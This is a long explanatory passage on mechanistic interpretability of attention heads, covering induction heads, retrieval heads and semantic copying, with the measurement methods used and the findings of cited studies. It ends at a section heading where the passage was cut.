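# Attention heads in copying and entity tracking, and how they get their names

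## What an attention head computes, and how its role is measured

An attention head is one of the small parallel units inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. At each point in a text, a head takes information from the words so far and adds it to the model's working state, where it can affect the choice of the next word. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyses one behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-2 small. Although that model is small by current standards, it has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers label each head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10.

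Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. They have identified attention heads that repeat earlier text, heads that suppress repetition, and heads that match a person or an object to what the text has associated with it. They give these heads short names such as "induction head" or "name mover head", often after reading the passages on which a head is most active. How far readers can trust such a name depends on what a head can compute and what the usual measurements detect.

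### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tokenizer that may have a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front, but split the name into "R" and "alph" without the space.

For every token the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as a learned embedding of that token. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, where heads move information between positions, and an MLP layer, a plain feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Neither layer overwrites the vector. Each adds to it:

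after attention: x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of all heads in the layer)

after the MLP: x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and that does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step converts these into probabilities for the next token.

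Because of these additions, a final logit is a sum of contributions, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vector. A researcher can therefore ask how much of the logit came from one head.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head has four learned matrices. Three of them turn the residual stream at each position into a query, a key and a value, which are short vectors with d entries (d is often 64 or 128). The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the comparison sets how much of each value it carries over. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give the standard formulas, which in slightly shorter notation are:

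A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)

head output = A V W_O

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per position. QKᵀ is a table of the dot products between every query and every key. The mask M excludes later positions, so no position receives information from words the model has yet to predict. The softmax exponentiates each score in a row and divides by the row's total, giving positive weights that sum to 1. The output matrix W_O maps the weighted sum of values back to the size of the residual stream.

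For example, a model might be predicting the token that follows the three-token text "tea and more". If d is 4, which is unrealistically small, and the query at "more" has dot products of 4, 0 and 0 with the three keys, dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which total 9.39, so the attention weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the value and output matrices together add 3 times each token's attention weight to that token's logit, "tea" gains 0.79 × 3, or about 2.4, while "and" and "more" gain about 0.3 each. The gain of 2.4 makes the odds of "tea" more than ten times higher relative to any token whose logit the head doesn't change.

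A token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores, though. If "tea" keeps its score of 2 but there are a hundred other tokens with scores of 0, its weight falls to about 0.07 and its gain to about 0.2. To single out one token in a long text, a head needs a much wider margin between that token's score and the rest.

The calculation has two halves, and Elhage and colleagues separate them by multiplying the matrices together in pairs. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which sets where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which sets what the head writes, given the token it attends to. Write x_i for the residual stream at the current position and x_j for the stream at an earlier one:

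score(i, j) = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d

what j adds at i = A(i, j) · x_j W_V W_O

So the current token affects how much the head takes from position j, but not what it takes. In a model with a single attention layer, a head that attends back to "keep" might raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues point out that the same head must then also raise the probability of the nonsensical "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the current token doesn't affect which words the head promotes. They frequently found bugs of this kind.

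An OV circuit counts as copying when attending to a token raises the logit of that same token, so that attending to "tea" raises the logit of "tea". Elhage and colleagues test for this with the eigenvalues of the full matrix that maps the attended token to the logits. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some set of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copy to a significant degree, although they warn that some tokens can lower their own logits even when all the eigenvalues are positive.

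Attention weights alone are weak evidence of what a head does. When nothing in the text matches, heads sometimes attend to a default token whose value vector is small, so even a large weight adds little to the head's output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews older experiments in which researchers drastically altered attention patterns without changing the predictions.

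### Heads that build on other heads

A head in the first layer receives only the tokens and their positions. Later heads also read what earlier heads have written to the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. This can change a later head's query, key or value. In Q-composition, an earlier head's output at the current position changes the query, and so changes where the later head attends. In K-composition, an earlier head's output at a position the later head might attend to changes the key there, and so changes how well that position matches the query. In V-composition, an earlier head's output at the attended position changes the value, so the later head moves information that the earlier head had copied from elsewhere.

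Induction heads, which continue a sequence the text has already used once, get their keys from an earlier head in this way. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper about a tool for browsing heads, gives an example that can't be seen from the tokens alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head in the model Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to a seemingly unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written information about Zambia at the position of "a". The later head's key side reads that information.

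In V-composition, two heads in sequence act like one extra head, called a virtual head, with its own attention pattern and its own OV matrix. For example, a head that attends to the subject of a clause, combined with one that attends to the previous clause, would act as a head that attends to the subject of the previous clause. GPT-2 small could have many virtual heads, since it has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads contributed little to the predictions of the small two-layer model they tested, but they suspect that larger models use them more.

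### Why a head is harder to summarise than a neuron

A neuron, a single unit of an MLP layer, is comparatively easy to show on a page. It has one number at each position, its activation, and it always writes along the same direction in the residual stream. Colouring each word of a passage by the activation gives the reader a fair picture of what the neuron responded to.

Luger and colleagues explain why the same method does not work for heads. A head combines two circuits, so a picture of where it attends does not show what it writes. It also acts on pairs of positions, and a passage of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs. Finally, its output can point in up to d independent directions, while a neuron's output has only one.

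The arithmetic of a head allows it to have several unrelated behaviours, and Luger and colleagues call such a head polysemantic. The head can write each behaviour in a different direction, so later components can distinguish them using that head's output alone. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things writes the same direction for both, so other neurons are needed to determine which was present.

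### Copying, binding and entity tracking

Much of the research on attention heads uses text in which the answer already appears in the context. In a simple copying task, for example, the model should repeat "Okafor" after "Mr Okafor signed the lease, and the landlord thanked Mr".

Binding is the model's internal record of which items in a text belong together. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces it with a text that describes a green square and a blue circle. The model could copy either colour, so to name the colour of the square it needs some record that "green" goes with "square".

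Entity tracking also involves changes of state. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) gives the example of a recipe in which the cook puts sliced onions in a frying pan, stirs until they are golden brown and transfers them to a plate. The onions are now cooked and on the plate, though the word "onions" appears only where the text mentions the pan. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) similarly treats binding, which covers static states, as a prerequisite for entity tracking, which also requires the model to update those states.

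### Measuring what a head does

Go back to the head that adds 2.4 to the logit of "tea", and suppose for simplicity that no later component reads its output.

**Ablation** tests whether the model needs the head. In zero ablation, the researcher reruns the model with the head's output replaced by zeros, which removes the 2.4 it added to "tea". Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. If the head adds 0.4 to "tea" on average across the set, mean ablation lowers the score for "tea" by about 2.0. The choice of reference set matters because mean ablation removes only what varies within it. If every text in the set calls for a name, mean ablation removes the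 information about which name the head was carrying but keeps the information that it was a name.

**Direct logit attribution** measures how much the head by itself raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. Without intervening on the model, the researcher multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its contribution to each logit, here 2.4 for "tea" and 0.3 each for "and" and "more". These figures are approximate because of the normalisation before the unembedding, and they leave out the head's effects through later heads and MLP layers. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a toolkit for experiments of this kind, lists the method alongside the closely related logit lens, which applies the same projection to the whole residual stream partway through the model.

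Researchers use **activation patching** to test whether a particular piece of information passes through the head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations reflect that the text is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence concerns a location, and an ablation may disturb any of these. To isolate the landmark, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an activation, and inserts it into the run on the first prompt. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carried information about the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate information about the language of the text. For the tea head, the researcher could save its output on "coffee and more" and insert it into the run on "tea and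 more". The logit for "tea" would fall by 2.4 and the logit for "coffee" would rise by 2.4, so the gap between them would shift by about 4.7.

Patching activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching from a corrupted prompt into an intact one tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Patching one site at a time can miss effects that depend on two sites together, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for several kinds of connection.

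**Path patching** tests which route a head's effect takes. An ordinary patch can change every component downstream. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method, swapped a head's output only on its direct routes to a chosen receiver, such as the query of one later head, or the logits. This distinguishes two cases that look identical under ordinary patching. Head A may affect the output only through head B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads from A and boosts or cancels the signal.

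In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any set of paths through the network. They treat finding which parts matter for a behaviour as a separate task from finding what those parts compute. They define a behaviour by its inputs and outputs on a specific dataset, and generally do not expect an explanation that is accurate on one dataset to be accurate on another.

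All of these methods can treat a head's input and output as whole vectors. To see what a vector contains, researchers break it into features, directions in the model's activations that each tend to stand for one concept. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Zhang and colleagues give typical dictionary sizes of 16 to 128 times the model's dimension, and note that the reconstruction is imperfect. Features are especially useful for studying the QK circuit, because its score is a product of a query side and a key side. Luger and colleagues can therefore write the score as a sum over pairs of features, one at each position, and see which pairs account for the attention.

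### From behaviour to a label

Researchers keep naming attention heads. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the "Rare Words Head", "Subword Merge Head", "Retrieval Head" and "Single Letter Head", among others. These names refer to different kinds of things. "Rare Words" describes the tokens a head attends to, while "Single Letter" comes from how a head treats the options in multiple-choice questions.

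An attention head applies the same QK and OV matrices to every text the model processes. Its label summarises its behaviour on all of that text in two or three words, which researchers often choose after examining one task or a few dozen striking passages. A good label would let someone predict what the head does on a passage nobody has checked. Luger and colleagues looked back over earlier studies and their own, and found that behaviour on the full distribution (ordinary text of the kind the model trained on) rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

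## Induction heads and literal copying

Text often repeats itself. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) estimate that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, have appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch. A model can therefore predict a good deal of text by finding where the current passage occurred before and repeating what came next. Induction heads do this, and their mechanism is among the best understood in any language model.

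### The two-head circuit

Suppose a story introduces a character called Thessaly Quill and, several paragraphs later, reaches the word "Thessaly" again. The name is too rare for the model to have memorised it in training, so "Quill" has to come from the context. If each name is a single token, two heads in different layers supply the answer in three steps:

1. At the first "Quill", a previous-token head attends to the position just before it and writes a record into the residual stream: the token before this one was "Thessaly".
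2. At the second "Thessaly", the induction head, which sits in a later layer, forms a query from the current token. Its key at "Quill" reads the record that the first head left there. Query and key match, so the head attends to "Quill".
3. The induction head's OV circuit raises the logit of the token it attends to, which is "Quill".

The first head affects the second through the second head's keys, so this is K-composition. The third step depends on the second head having a copying OV circuit, with mostly positive eigenvalues. A head with the same attention pattern but a different OV circuit would attend to the right position and write something else.

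One layer isn't enough for this, because a head in the first layer can compare "Thessaly" with "Quill" only as tokens, and the token "Quill" contains no information about the word before it. With the record of the preceding word in place, the circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Researchers usually write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B].

### The induction score and what it leaves out

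Elhage and colleagues (2021) used the name "induction heads" for a loose cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined them by a behavioural test instead. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens, then repeated it. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, which they call prefix matching, and raise the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on grammar or memorised phrases.

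The attention half of this test has become the usual induction score. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write it as follows, for a sequence of N tokens repeated once:

I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. In the six-token text "tea and more tea and more", N is 3. The score averages the weight from the second "tea" to the first "and", and the weight from the second "and" to the first "more". If these weights are 0.9 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8.

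Strong induction heads stand out on this measure. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) found that the top head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011. Godey and Artzi count any head scoring above 0.3 as an induction head, but such cut-offs may not carry over between studies. Bajaj and colleagues report average scores of 0.26 to 0.54 across the heads of their models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Taken literally, this would mean that a typical head in Mistral 7B puts about half its attention on one token out of more than a thousand. That is hard to believe, so their scores are probably on a different scale from the one the formula suggests.

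The formula has no term for what the head writes. Olsson and colleagues report scores for individual heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that show how much this can matter. One head that plainly copies repeated text scores 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another, which helps to translate between languages by matching words by meaning, scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Ranking the two by attention alone would put the translation head first.

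Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested what the omission costs in practice. They wanted to find the training passages that build an induction head. For this they used influence functions, which estimate how a chosen measurement on the model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They tried two measurements. The first was a QK-only prefix-matching score. The second was a probe of the whole head, which adds up how far the head's output raises the logit of each correct copy:

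probe = Σ r(t) · u(y(t)), summed over positions t and averaged over sequences

r(t) is the head's output at position t, y(t) is the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and u(y) is that token's column in the unembedding matrix. When Chen and colleagues duplicated the top-ranked passages in training, those chosen with the whole-head probe did more to strengthen induction than those chosen with the QK-only score. They conclude that the value and output matrices matter for identifying the data that teaches a head to copy.

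Once a head is known to copy, a rising prefix-matching score is still good evidence that it is copying more strongly. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, Chen and colleagues zero-ablated L3H3 at successive points in training, using sequences of the form A B C … A B, where the correct next token is C. The resulting drop in C's logit tracked the head's prefix-matching score over training. A high score on an unfamiliar head is weaker evidence of copying, because some heads find the match but write something else.

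### From small models to large ones

Elhage and colleagues studied models with two attention layers and no MLPs, which were small enough for them to trace the induction circuit in the weights. Induction heads appeared to be the main source of in-context learning in these models. In-context learning has several definitions. Olsson and colleagues use it to mean that models predict tokens better when they have more context, and they measure it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, in units called nats. If the loss falls by 0.4 nats, the correct token has become about 1.5 times as probable.

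Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same window. The models' predictions also changed in ways that induction heads would explain. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", where an induction head would wrongly predict "Dursley" because that name followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

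Two things that happen at the same time need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. In one experiment they changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

new key at j = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1)

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. This gives a head the information about the previous token that it would otherwise need a second head to supply. One-layer models with this change acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training than usual.

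In the other experiment, Olsson and colleagues removed heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. Removing most other heads increased it, apparently because the damaged model was worse at predicting from general knowledge and so had more to gain from context. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues regard the same result as proof that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only as suggestive evidence that these heads account for most of it.

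"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of its full-scale models, because the compute needed for a complete set grows faster than model size. Its evidence that induction heads drive most in-context learning in large models is therefore mainly correlational. Something else that forms during the same period of training could be responsible, or the mechanism could change later while the total amount of in-context learning stays the same.

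Chen and colleagues have since added causal evidence by retraining models on altered data. They deleted or duplicated up to 10% of the training passages, chosen for their influence on an induction head, and in-context learning fell or rose along with the induction score. But these passages were full of repetition, much of it XML and LaTeX code, and might also have taught the models other ways to use context. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 160 million parameters.

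### How many heads share the work

If a handful of labelled heads did all the copying, removing them would stop it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 small. The model reads 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and its induction gain is its average loss on the first block minus its average loss on the second. The intact model cannot predict the first block, where its loss is 12.61 nats, but it gets the copy almost entirely right, with a loss of 0.21 nats, so its gain is 12.40.

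Wang mean-ablated the five heads with the highest induction scores. This raised the loss on the second block to 7.65, eliminating 60.8% of the gain.

To find the rest of the machinery, Wang used only the model's weights. For each pair of heads in different layers, a coupling coefficient measures how well the directions that the earlier head writes line up with those that the later head reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

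W is the earlier head's OV matrix and, for K-composition, R is the later head's QK matrix. The bars denote the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An algorithm then grouped the heads into communities by which pairs were unusually strongly coupled. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, and ablating it removed 94.7% of the gain. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the community removed a median of 1.9%.

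Removing two parts of this community together does far more damage than removing each one separately. L4H11, a previous-token head, has the strongest K-composition of any head into each of the five induction heads. Without it, the model loses only 1.9% of the gain. Without the 24 other members that aren't induction heads, it loses 13.5%. When Wang removed L4H11 and those 24 together, leaving the five induction heads in place, the model lost 72.9%. The most likely explanation is that several heads can supply the record of the previous token, so copying fails only when most of them are gone.

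Wang repeated the experiment on other models, with these results:

| Model | Heads in the community | Gain lost: top five induction heads | Gain lost: whole community | Gain lost: as many random heads from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
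| Pythia 2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

A loss above 100% means that the model predicted the copy worse than the first block. Wang also tested GPT-Neo 125M, but random removals in that model destroyed 63.5% of the gain, so the result provides little evidence about induction.

In GPT-2 medium and large, the five top-scoring heads hardly matter on their own. This may be partly because the list stops at five. GPT-2 large has 720 heads, and the sixth or twentieth could be an ordinary induction head. The result shows that a short list of top scorers can miss nearly everything that matters for the behaviour, but not that the missing heads work in some other way. The communities are not dedicated to copying either, since ablating the one in GPT-2 small also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats.

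Such redundancy would explain why removing a single head often does little. Saldaña Ulloa zero-ablated the top induction head in each of the eight models and compared the drop in performance on a synthetic copying task with the drop from ablating 24 random heads. The effect was clear in OPT 125M and Pythia 160M, barely significant in Pythia 410M, and weak or absent in the GPT-2 family.

Saldaña Ulloa also removed the whole MLP block in the same layer as the head, which damaged copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia 70M, the copying measure fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. The comparison is uneven because an MLP block is far larger than one head, but it does show that the attention heads don't produce copying alone. In Wang's study of GPT-2 small, removing the 1,000 neurons with the strongest connections into the five induction heads destroyed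 19.5% of the gain, while removing the top 100 destroyed less than 1%. The MLPs' contribution therefore seems to be spread thinly over many neurons.

Bajaj and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four larger models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They borrowed their design from experiments on human memory. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated one word from the middle of the list, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each listed word coming next. They averaged the results over 5,000 shuffled lists to cancel out any associations between the words. Five of the eight models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. Base Mistral favoured the repeated word itself, and Llama showed little preference.

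The researchers then removed up to 300 heads, starting with those that had the highest induction scores. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, the probability of the following word fell from 0.0042 with one head removed to 0.0002 with a hundred removed. In Mistral, it fell from 0.043 to 0.014. Removing a hundred random heads from outside the top 300 made the following word more likely in every model except base Gemma, so general damage can't explain the fall. The rise might mean that some of the random heads normally work against copying.

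The probabilities are small. An even spread over 500 words would give each word 0.002, so the preference in Qwen was only about twice that to begin with. One repeated word is a weak sign that the whole list is about to repeat, much weaker than Wang's long repeated block. A second task made it explicit that the model had to repeat a list. The prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by its exact repetition, and then a new list for the model to repeat. Removing induction heads reduced Llama's and Qwen's performance more than removing random heads did, even though Llama had hardly favoured the following word in the first task.

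The copying heads in these models are also spread widely across the layers. Bajaj and colleagues found that ablating heads in only the upper or only the lower half of the layers had less effect than ablating the same number across the whole model.

### Models with a built-in copier

Godey and Artzi approached the subject from the other side and built a copying mechanism into the model. Their copy-paste head sits at the output, next to the unembedding. It compares a query at the current position with a key at every position so far, as attention does, but turns the resulting weights α directly into probabilities for the tokens at those positions:

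p_copy(v) = sum of α(j) over all positions j that hold token v

p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_vocab(v) + λ · p_copy(v)

p_vocab is the model's usual prediction, and λ is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how far the model relies on the copier at this step. The gate gets no separate instruction about when to copy. The model learns it from ordinary next-token training.

Godey and Artzi trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without the copier and tested them on random sequences repeated once. On sequences totalling 128 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 heads with an induction score above 0.3, while the copy-paste models had 4. The copy-paste models still copied better. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 from uniform guessing, while its copy-paste counterpart predicted that half almost perfectly.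 The number of induction heads is evidently a poor measure of how well a model copies.

The copier seems to replace the induction head but not the previous-token head. To point at "Quill" after the second "Thessaly", it needs a key at "Quill" showing that "Thessaly" came before it, and only the layers below can provide that information.

The copier's extra output accounts for only part of the improvement. In an ordinary model, the gradient (the signal that tells each weight how to change) reaches the layers below through the unembedding, which loses over 99% of it, measured by length. The copier adds a second, much wider path. When Godey and Artzi blocked that path but kept the copier's output, most of the benefit disappeared.

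### Retrieval heads in long contexts

Copying is harder when the source is tens of thousands of tokens back and no repeated phrase helps locate it. The standard test is the needle in a haystack, in which researchers hide a short statement, the needle, in a long stretch of irrelevant text and ask a question that the needle answers. When the needle was a seven-digit number, Godey and Artzi found that models whose attention reaches back only 256 tokens succeeded 99.4% of the time with the copier and 14.3% without it.

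In ordinary models this task depends on what Wu and colleagues named retrieval heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes how they find them with the needle test. A head copies a token if, at the moment the model generates it, the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. The retrieval score is then a simple share:

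retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copies / all tokens in the needle

Retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of a model's heads, according to *DySCO* (2026), which uses them to improve long-context generation. Most other heads attend mainly to nearby text, so engineers can save memory by keeping the full context only for the retrieval heads.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes retrieval heads from induction heads by what triggers them. An induction head responds to a local repetition, while a retrieval head copies a distant passage to answer a question. But the retrieval score doesn't separate the two cleanly. Once the model has produced the first few words of the needle, those words are a repetition, and an ordinary induction head could find the rest. Like the induction score, the retrieval score measures only where a head attends, so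 ablation is needed to show that these heads matter.

That evidence is fairly strong. Wu and colleagues found that masking retrieval heads sharply reduced factual accuracy on long contexts, while masking other heads did not. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) extends the test to models that read images as well as text. It identifies the heads with needle tests, then masks them while the model answers questions about realistic long documents and slide decks that were not used to select the heads. Scores fell from 48.2% to 5.7% on the documents and from 71.2% to 8.9% on the slides. Masking randomly chosen heads also reduced the scores, to 32.2% and 52.6%. So about 38% of the fall on the documents and 30% of the fall on the slides could be general damage, and the rest is specific to the retrieval heads.

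Random heads are an imperfect comparison if the retrieval heads cluster in certain layers, since some layers may be more sensitive than others. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count items in long texts, avoids this problem by comparing heads within the same layers. The researchers ranked heads in a Qwen and a Gemma model on one set of inputs and ablated them on another, while each model listed city or flower names from the context in its written reasoning. Removing the top-ranked heads impaired the model's ability to produce the next name more than removing the same number of other heads from those layers.

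These heads can attend over long distances partly because many current models represent position with rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of entries in the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. Some pairs rotate quickly, while others rotate so slowly that they change little over thousands of tokens, so a match in the slow pairs can survive a long distance. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* cites causal evidence from Chiang and Yogatama (2025), who masked the slowly rotating entries in the retrieval heads of three models and found that long-context question answering collapsed. Masking the fast entries caused no similar collapse.

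Some researchers now use the ablation as a training tool. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) generates answers to questions with both the intact model and a copy whose retrieval heads are masked, then trains the model to prefer the intact version's answers.

The needle test counts only word-for-word copying, so a head that finds the right passage could score close to zero if the model answers in its own words. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* therefore scores heads by how much attention flows from the question to the relevant passage, regardless of the words the model produces.

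## Copying by meaning rather than by exact token

A text often refers back to something in different words. In a list of French words followed by their English translations, "chiens" appears before "dogs", so there is no earlier "dogs" to copy. An induction head that responds only to exact repetition cannot help predict "dogs", but many heads match on something looser than the exact token. Researchers have to decompose a head's attention score to find out what it matches on.

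### Splitting a head's score into features

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a method for this, which they call QK attribution. They first write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features:

x_i = Σ a_f(i) · v_f + bias + error

Here a_f(i) is how active feature f is at position i, v_f is the feature's direction, and the error is whatever the features fail to capture. The attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

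score(i, j) = Σ a_f(i) · a_g(j) · (v_f W_Q W_Kᵀ v_gᵀ) / √d + terms for bias and error

OV attribution does the same for what the head writes. Each of its terms pairs a value feature g at the attended position with an output feature h at the current one:

contribution of g to h = A(i, j) · a_g(j) · a_h(i) · (v_g W_V W_O v_hᵀ)

Kamath and colleagues tried the method on Claude Haiku 3.5 with a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, where the model predicts "Sally". The heads that carried "Sally" forward gave it a high score because it was a name and because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. In the standard account of induction, the score would instead come from a match between the second "Aunt" and information stored at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". To test the role of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, the researchers removed them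 from "Sally", but only from the input to the keys of the relevant heads (3% to 10% of all heads). The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

Even the previous-token heads in this example depended on meaning. Their scores came mostly from pairing a first name on the query side with a title, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side, although the analysis left out the effect of position.

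A single head can also combine exact and loose matches. When the text says "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", the query feature for "Mary" pairs with a key feature for "token after 'Mary'", and the features for aunts' and uncles' names pair with each other. If the first pair adds 3 to the score of "Sue" and the second adds 1, the total is 4. If the later sentence had mentioned Aunt Jane instead, the score would be 1, because only the second pair would still match.

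QK attribution has limits. It accounts for a token's attention score but not directly for its attention weight. In models with rotary encoding, part of the score comes from position, which the residual stream doesn't contain.

### A head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues used both attributions on a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that at first looked like an ordinary induction head. In a passage of verse, it attended from the end of "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm". But its strongest attention in that passage was from "gleam", which hadn't occurred before, to the line break after "dream".

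QK attribution explained the match. The top query-side feature stood for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the top key-side feature stood for a line break after an "ee" sound. This is the usual induction arrangement, with a vowel sound in place of a token. On the OV side, as in a literal induction head, a feature for "the current token is a line break" led to a feature for "say a line break". The head raises the logit of a line break after "gleam" because a line break followed the earlier word that rhymes with it.

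Luger and colleagues found other heads that match loosely. Some match words with their translations, some match antonyms, some match kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and some match the first items of two lists. Literal copying was common in the early layers, while heads in the middle layers tended to match more loosely.

The induction score measures these heads poorly. Luger and colleagues compute it on ordinary text, but it counts attention only where the current token has occurred before, so the link from "gleam" to "dream" doesn't raise the score. The poetry head's exact matches do count, so it could look like a weak ordinary induction head.

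The account of the poetry head is detailed, but it comes from tracing one pair of positions in one passage, and it relies on the features being named correctly. A more demanding test would use new verse, with rhymes on other vowels and near-rhymes that are spelled alike but sound different ("bread" and "bead").

### Long matches and short ones

Exact matching also has more than one form. Models have many induction heads that seem redundant, but *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found a difference between two of them in GPT-2 small. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on attention layer outputs and examined the ten features that each head contributed to most. The features for L5H1 responded to "long" induction, where two or more consecutive tokens match an earlier passage (A B C … A B → C). L5H5 mainly handled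 single-token matches.

The researchers then checked this without the autoencoders. On random sequences with a one-token match, L5H1 had an induction score below 0.3, while L5H5 scored 0.7. With two or more matching tokens, L5H1 rose above 0.7. The researchers also took real passages with a long match and replaced the first of the two matching tokens with a random one, leaving a one-token match. L5H1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, meaning it had almost stopped attending to the expected token, while L5H5 still scored 0.43.

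The usual induction test would not show this difference. After the first token of the repeated block, every match is at least two tokens long, so both heads do well.

The length of the match isn't the only basis for choosing between several earlier occurrences of a word. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes 16 heads that attend far back in a text and copy what followed the current token at one of its earlier occurrences. The study compared the heads' choices with those of another method. Where the two differed and the heads were right, the occurrence they chose was usually not the most recent, and it usually had no preceding token in common with the current passage, so the length of the match can't explain the choice.

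### Copying a word's meaning

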